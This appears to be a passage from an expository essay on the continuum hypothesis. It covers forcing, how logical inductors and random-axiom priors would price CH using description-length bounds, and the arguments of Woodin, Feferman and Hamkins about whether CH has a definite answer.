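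In 1963 Paul Cohen proved that ZFC cannot prove CH either, using a method he called forcing. It starts from a countable model M of ZFC and adds one new real, an infinite sequence of bits, for each member of the set that has size ℵ2 in M. At any point in the construction we have made only finitely many decisions, such as "bit 5 of real 17 is a 1". Only countably many requirements on the new reals can be described in M, so we can take them one at a time and add decisions that meet them. For example, whatever we have decided so far, we can still make reals 17 and 18 differ in some later bit. The same is true of every pair, so all the new reals are different.

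Adding these reals to M, along with everything that can be built from them, gives a larger model of ZFC. Cohen showed that each value of any new function can be narrowed down within M to countably many candidates. This means the larger model has no function that pairs off the old ℵ1 with the old ℵ2, which would have reduced the number of new reals to ℵ1. The larger model therefore has at least ℵ2 reals, and CH is false in it.

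Forcing can also make CH true. Given a model with many reals, we can add a list of length ℵ1 that contains all of them, without adding any new reals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, William Easton showed in the autumn of 1963 that ZFC puts almost no limit on the number of reals, which could be ℵ1, ℵ2, ℵ17 or far larger. An older theorem by Julius König excludes a few values, such as ℵω, the first size above all of ℵ1, ℵ2, ℵ3 and so on. Some questions outside set theory are also independent of ZFC. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) gives the example of a conjecture by Irving Kaplansky about Banach algebras, which are structures from mathematical analysis.

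### CH in 805 bits

For a logical inductor over ZFC, the Occam bound keeps the limiting probability of CH at least C · 2^(−κ(CH)) away from 0 and 1, if ZFC is consistent. To estimate κ(CH), we can write CH in a language with 18 symbols: nine for logic, equality and membership, seven variables, and two names for definitions. Each symbol takes 5 bits. Brackets are unnecessary if every operator comes before its arguments.

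Here, a set B covers a set A if some function maps B, or part of B, onto A. The continuum hypothesis (CH) states that for every set A of reals, either the whole numbers cover A or A covers the reals.

| Part of the sentence | Symbols |
|---|---|
| Definition: the ordered pair (b, a) is in f | 39 |
| Definition: B covers A | 32 |
| w is the set of whole numbers | 50 |
| r is the set of all subsets of w | 15 |
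| For every subset A of r, w covers A or A covers r | 19 |
| Symbols that join the last three parts | 6 |
| Total | 161 |

The sentence therefore takes 805 bits. A fixed program can expand the definitions, so κ(CH) is at most 805 plus a constant. A better coding might shorten the sentence.

If we absorb the constant into C, the limiting price of CH is between C · 2^(−805) and 1 − C · 2^(−805), where 2^(−805) is about 5 × 10^(−243). C may be much smaller than 2^(−805). In the earlier example of a market that weights traders by code length, a trader with a 10,000-bit code gave a C of about 2^(−10,004), so the trader's code length weakens the bound far more than the complexity of CH does.

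The negation of CH is one symbol, or 5 bits, longer than CH, so the bound is practically the same for both sentences and allows almost every price between 0 and 1.

The logical induction criterion doesn't narrow this range any further. Suppose an inductor over ZFC has a limiting price of 1/2 for CH. We can make a new market by giving 99 times as much weight to the worlds in which CH is true. The new price of a sentence φ is

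(99 · P(φ and CH) + P(φ and not CH)) / (99 · P(CH) + P(not CH)),

capped at 1, where P is the old price on the same day. The limiting price of CH is now 99 percent.

If a trader could exploit the new market, a copy of it could exploit the old one. Whenever the original trader buys a share of φ at the new price q, the copy buys 99 shares of "φ and CH" and one share of "φ and not CH". It pays for them by selling 99q shares of CH and q shares of "not CH". The copy gains 99 times as much as the original trader in worlds where CH is true, and the same amount in all other worlds. It would therefore have bounded losses and unbounded gains, which is impossible in the old market.

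Replacing 99 with other factors can bring the limiting price of CH as close as we like to any number between 0 and 1. This construction is close to Garrabrant and colleagues' method for conditioning a market on a sentence, though they do not give the construction itself. The Occam bound also holds in the new market, with a constant at most 50 times smaller.

### A symbol for CH

Suppose we add a symbol c to the language, with an axiom that c is true exactly when CH is. The sentence "c" takes 5 bits, while CH takes 805. Since the axioms prove that c and CH are equivalent, they have the same limiting price, and the bound on that price now contains 2^(−5) instead of 2^(−805).

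This doesn't make CH more probable, because C can shrink to compensate. For example, if the limiting price were 2^(−100), C would be at most 2^(−95) for the new language. The invariance constant between the two languages is about 800 bits, which is nearly all of CH's complexity in the first language.

CH and its negation can also have very different complexities on a contrived machine. Suppose the machine prints CH if its input begins with a 1, and needs a thousand 0s before it runs any ordinary program. CH then has a complexity of 1 bit, and its negation more than 1,000 bits. The rule that a negation needs only a few more bits holds on machines where a short piece of code can add a "not" to the output of any program.

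### How to divide the alternatives

The probability of CH depends on which alternatives we list. If we list only CH and its negation, their near-symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2 by the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probabilities when there is no reason to prefer one. We could instead list the possible cardinalities of the reals and weight each one by the length of its name. The table compares several choices, with ℵn written as ℵ followed by either n strokes or n in binary.

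| Alternatives | Weights | Probability of CH |
|---|---|---|
| CH, not CH | Equal | 50% |
| Every set is in L; CH is true but some set is not in L; CH is false | Equal | 66.7% |
| ℵ1 to ℵ10 | Equal | 10% |
| ℵ1, ℵ2, ℵ3, ... | 1 bit for each stroke | 50% |
| ℵ1, ℵ2, ℵ3, ... | 5 bits for each stroke | 96.9% |
| ℵ1, ℵ2, ℵ3, ... | 5 bits for each binary digit | 93.8% |

The second row divides CH into two cases, which raises its probability. The third row divides the negation instead. In the last three rows, ℵ1 gets a relatively large share of the probability because it comes first and has the shortest name, though the exact share depends on the notation.

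A logical inductor has to satisfy the Occam bound for the members of all these lists at once, which is easy because the guaranteed minimum prices are so small. The list ℵ1, ℵ2, ℵ3, ... is also incomplete, since ZFC allows the number of reals to be larger than every size on it. The sentences "there are more than ℵ1 reals", "there are more than ℵ2 reals" and so on are all consistent together. By uniform non-dogmatism, their limiting prices all stay above some ε > 0, so the limiting prices of the alternatives on the list add up to at most 1 − ε.

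### Random theories that may include V = L

Demski's prior settles CH by drawing axioms at random. If the process starts with ZFC, it may draw CH, its negation, or another axiom that implies one of them. For example, V = L, the statement that every set is in Gödel's universe L, implies CH. Martin's Maximum (MM) implies the negation of CH. Matthew Foreman, Menachem Magidor and Saharon Shelah introduced MM in 1988 and proved that under it there are exactly ℵ2 reals. MM is a forcing axiom, which roughly means it states that the universe already contains good approximations to the objects that certain kinds of forcing would add.

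A toy version of the process shows the effect of these axioms. In it, each axiom has a name, and its negation is half as likely to come up as the axiom. The figures hold if MM is consistent with ZFC.

| Axioms with names | Probability of CH |
|---|---|
| CH | 66.7% |
| CH, V = L | 77.8% |
| CH, MM | 44.4% |
| CH, V = L, MM | 58.0% |

In the last case, the first draw settles CH with probability 7/9. Otherwise it is "not V = L" or "not MM", which leaves CH open but rules out one of the axioms that would settle it.

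Long axioms have much less influence in a language without such names. In the version of the process that Jeremy Hahn describes, the chance of drawing a sentence is proportional to 2^(−length). Without the two definitions, the version of CH above grows from 161 symbols to 266, or 1,330 bits. Each symbol takes five bits, so one extra symbol reduces a sentence's weight by a factor of 32. V = L and MM both need definitions of their own. If V = L took 20 more symbols than CH, the process would draw it 2^100 times less often than CH. The negation of CH has one more symbol than CH, so if only these two sentences mattered, CH would have a probability of 97 percent. But if the language had a basic symbol for "strictly larger than" and none for "covers", CH would have the extra symbol, and its probability would drop to 3 percent.

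These figures still ignore the effect of sentences drawn earlier. This version of CH is 1,330 bits long, so the chance of drawing it at any one step is about one in 10^400, and the process usually draws vast numbers of shorter sentences first. Some combination of those sentences may settle CH before either CH or its negation is drawn, and nobody knows whether such combinations are more likely to imply CH or its negation.

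Set theorists do not choose axioms for their brevity. Asperó and Schindler (2019), in *Martin's Maximum++ implies Woodin's Axiom (∗)*, remark that many have rejected V = L as an "undesirable minimalistic assumption" about the universe. For instance, Dana Scott proved that V = L rules out measurable cardinals, which are very large infinite sets that many set theorists want to study. V = L would fit a preference for a simple universe, but not for one with as many sets as possible.

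### Why computation is no evidence

In sequence prediction, enough data can overcome a poor choice of prior weights. This doesn't happen with CH, because ZFC + CH and ZFC + not CH prove exactly the same sentences of arithmetic.

To see why, suppose that ZFC + CH proves an arithmetical sentence φ. All the axioms of ZFC + CH hold in L, so φ is true in L. L has the same whole numbers as the full universe, so φ is true there too. This argument works within ZFC, so ZFC alone proves φ. Now suppose that ZFC + not CH proves φ. Then φ is true in the model that Cohen's forcing produces. Forcing adds new sets of whole numbers but no new whole numbers, so φ was already true in the original model. This argument also works within ZFC, so ZFC alone again proves φ.

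Every statement about what a particular program does is a sentence of arithmetic. If a program halts, both theories prove that it does, and if one theory proves that a program never halts, so does the other. A Bayesian who compares the two theories by their arithmetical theorems therefore never changes the odds between them. Two people who start with probabilities of 97 percent and 3 percent for CH will never get closer, however many of these theorems they check.

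Shares in CH never pay out in a market over ZFC, because CH is independent of ZFC. The market's construction determines the value their price converges to.

An inductor may still connect CH with arithmetical sentences that ZFC leaves open. For example, let H again be the sentence that the 215-state machine never halts. The limiting price of H could be slightly higher conditional on CH than conditional on its negation, and adding H as an axiom would then raise the price of CH. But the argument above also applies to ZFC + H, so this theory gives no reason to favour CH or its negation. The connection would come from the prior, and later theorems of arithmetic could not confirm or correct it.

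If the machine halts, a long enough run proves the halting sentence, but running a program would never show whether the continuum hypothesis is true or false.

### Large cardinals and definable sets

Gödel hoped that stronger axioms would settle CH. The main candidates were large cardinal axioms, which assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. These axioms have new arithmetical consequences. Many prove that ZFC is consistent, for instance, and therefore that the 215-state machine never halts.

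But Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay showed that forcing preserves a large cardinal if the forcing is small relative to that cardinal. Making CH true or false takes only a small forcing. So if ZFC plus a standard large cardinal axiom is consistent, it remains consistent when we add either CH or its negation. Both resulting theories again prove the same arithmetical sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with strong enough large cardinals, forcing cannot change the truth value of any sentence of second-order arithmetic, which is about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. CH is one level higher because it is about sets of reals.

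Large cardinals do settle versions of CH for sets with suitable definitions. Cantor and Ivar Bendixson proved that every infinite closed set of reals is either countable or as large as the set of all reals. Mikhail Suslin extended this result to a wider class of sets, and large cardinals extend it to a much wider one.

The set theorist Donald Martin thought that these theorems, even if counted as confirming instances of CH, provide very little evidence for it, because the sets in question are unusual. The proofs show that each of these sets, if uncountable, contains a perfect set, a kind of closed set that has as many members as there are reals. By the axiom of choice, there are uncountable sets of reals that contain no perfect set, and the theorems do not determine their sizes. A logical inductor gives the theorems a limiting price of 1 whether we condition on CH or on its negation, so they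 do not change the limiting odds of CH.

Martin also noticed that a definable counterexample to CH would refute it, but no number of results about definable sets could prove it. For a while, Foreman and Magidor tried to show that large cardinals also exclude a third type of counterexample, a definable ranking of the reals into ℵ2 levels. In 1991 Woodin proved that they don't, since given large cardinals, forcing can produce a universe with such a ranking. Large cardinals don't imply that the actual universe has one, so this version of CH remains as open as CH itself.

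### What the price could be a probability of

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the limiting prices as a weighted average over all consistent worlds. For a market over ZFC, these worlds are the completions of ZFC, so the limiting price of CH is the total weight of the completions in which CH is true. Whether this price is also the probability of some fact depends on what CH is about.

Gödel held that sets exist independently of any axioms, so CH must be true or false, and its independence from ZFC shows only that ZFC describes the sets incompletely. On this view, an inductor's price for CH could express a degree of belief about a fact. But inductors with limiting prices of 1 percent and 99 percent both satisfy the logical induction criterion, and no proof in ZFC can establish which price is closer to the truth. A realist has to look for evidence in arguments for new axioms.

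Woodin has made such arguments on both sides. He first looked for axioms that would settle every sentence about H(ω2) in a way that no forcing could change. H(ω2) is the part of the universe containing the sets that can be built up using at most ℵ1 elements at each level, and it is large enough that CH can be stated as a sentence about it. Assuming large cardinals and the unproved Strong Ω Conjecture, he proved that such axioms exist and that all of them imply that CH is false. One of them, axiom (∗), stands out because it makes true as many sentences of a certain form as possible. It implies that there are exactly ℵ2 reals.

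The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a partly parallel case for CH. In 1985 Woodin proved that, given large cardinals, CH settles, in the same sense, every sentence asserting that some set of reals has a property of a certain simple kind. CH is essentially the only axiom of that form that does so. Extending the result to more complex sentences depends on open conjectures. Peter Koellner and Woodin showed in 2009 that, for larger parts of the universe, if any theory settles everything in this sense, another does the same but gives the opposite answer on CH.

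Woodin later argued for CH on the basis of a proposed universe called Ultimate L. It would be built in an orderly way, as L is, but would have room for all the known large cardinals. The axiom that every set belongs to Ultimate L would imply CH and avoid the usual objection to V = L. According to the encyclopedia, however, competing axioms have the same advantages, and one of them implies that CH is false.

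The case for ℵ2 gained support when Asperó and Schindler (2021) proved that MM++, a strengthened form of MM, implies axiom (∗). Set theorists had arrived at the two axioms in different ways and knew that both imply that there are ℵ2 reals, but whether the axioms were compatible had been open since the 1990s. The strengthening is necessary, because *Strong forcing axioms and the continuum problem* (2023) reports that MM++ is strictly stronger than MM. In *Another proof that MM++ implies Woodin's axiom (∗)*, Viale (2021) reworks the argument with tools from the logic of infinitely long sentences. He assumes many large cardinals, but needs MM++ only for forcings up to a certain size.

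A realist may take the agreement between the two axioms as a sign that they describe the actual universe. A defender of CH can reply that both reflect the same preference for a universe that is as rich as possible with respect to forcing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated axioms. The theorem has little effect on limiting prices. It shows that the price of axiom (∗) is at least that of MM++, but the price of "not CH" was already at least as high as either.

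Solomon Feferman denied that CH is a definite problem. He accepted that statements about whole numbers are true or false, but considered the idea of an arbitrary set of reals too vague to give CH a definite meaning. He proposed a formal system that uses ordinary logic for the whole numbers and the reals. For statements about all sets of reals, it uses only intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. He conjectured that the system cannot prove "CH or not CH", and Michael Rathjen later proved the conjecture. The result depends on Feferman's choice of where to apply each logic, which a realist can reject. Every logical inductor gives "CH or not CH" a limiting price of 1, because the criterion assumes ordinary logic throughout. If Feferman is right, the prices of CH and its negation still add up to 1, but they are not probabilities of being true.

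Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many universes of sets and that CH is already settled by set theorists' detailed knowledge of how it behaves in them. The price cannot readily be interpreted as the proportion of these universes in which CH is true. Forcing leads from every universe to some in which CH is true and others in which it is false, but this gives no natural way to count or weight them.

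One version of the many-universes view counts a statement as true only if it is true in every universe reachable by forcing or by undoing a forcing. On this version, CH has no truth value. Woodin objects that, given large cardinals and the Ω Conjecture, a fixed and comparatively small part of the universes would determine a wide class of truths about all sets. He thinks this conflicts with the idea that the universe of sets is too rich to describe from below. A supporter could reject that idea or propose a different collection of universes, but according to the encyclopedia, the burden is on the supporter.

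Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, also argues that no new axiom will ever settle CH to everyone's satisfaction. Set theorists have worked for decades in universes where CH is true and in others where it is false, and both kinds seem good to them. If a new principle implied CH, they would reject it as a general truth about sets, because they already know universes where CH fails. He compares this to people who know Manhattan rejecting a principle that implies only Brooklyn exists.

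According to Hamkins, this resistance is an accident of history. He imagines that Newton and Leibniz had described infinitesimals, the infinitely small quantities of early calculus, as members of a second number system that extends the reals. Mathematicians would have used these "hyperreal" numbers for centuries and would eventually have wanted axioms that describe them uniquely, as the usual axioms describe the reals. ZFC + CH provides such a description, because it proves that there is exactly one smallest field of the required kind, up to relabelling its members. Alan Dow's 1984 work shows that this uniqueness fails whenever CH does, so the two are equivalent. In this imagined history, mathematicians would have accepted CH before anyone discovered forcing, and would have seen universes without CH as oddities.

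Hamkins considers an objection based on Jean Esterle's result that, even without CH, a unique field of this kind fits inside all the others. Mathematicians could therefore have chosen that field as the hyperreals. He replies that without CH other natural candidates would have different structures, while under CH they all have the same structure. He accepts that the argument is weaker in actual history, where mathematicians made calculus rigorous without infinitesimals. Other histories might have led to axioms that contradict CH, such as forcing axioms or Solovay's idea that the number of reals is extremely large, though Hamkins finds the examples he knows less convincing.

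He quotes Timothy Williamson's remark that we cannot resolve CH by tossing a coin and adopting whichever axiom comes up, because we want to know whether CH is true. Demski's prior does choose its axioms at random, weighted by length. The mathematicians in Hamkins's story have a reason for their choice, but it depends on which number systems they use. Their standard theory would be ZFC + CH, and every logical inductor over that theory gives CH a limiting price of 1.
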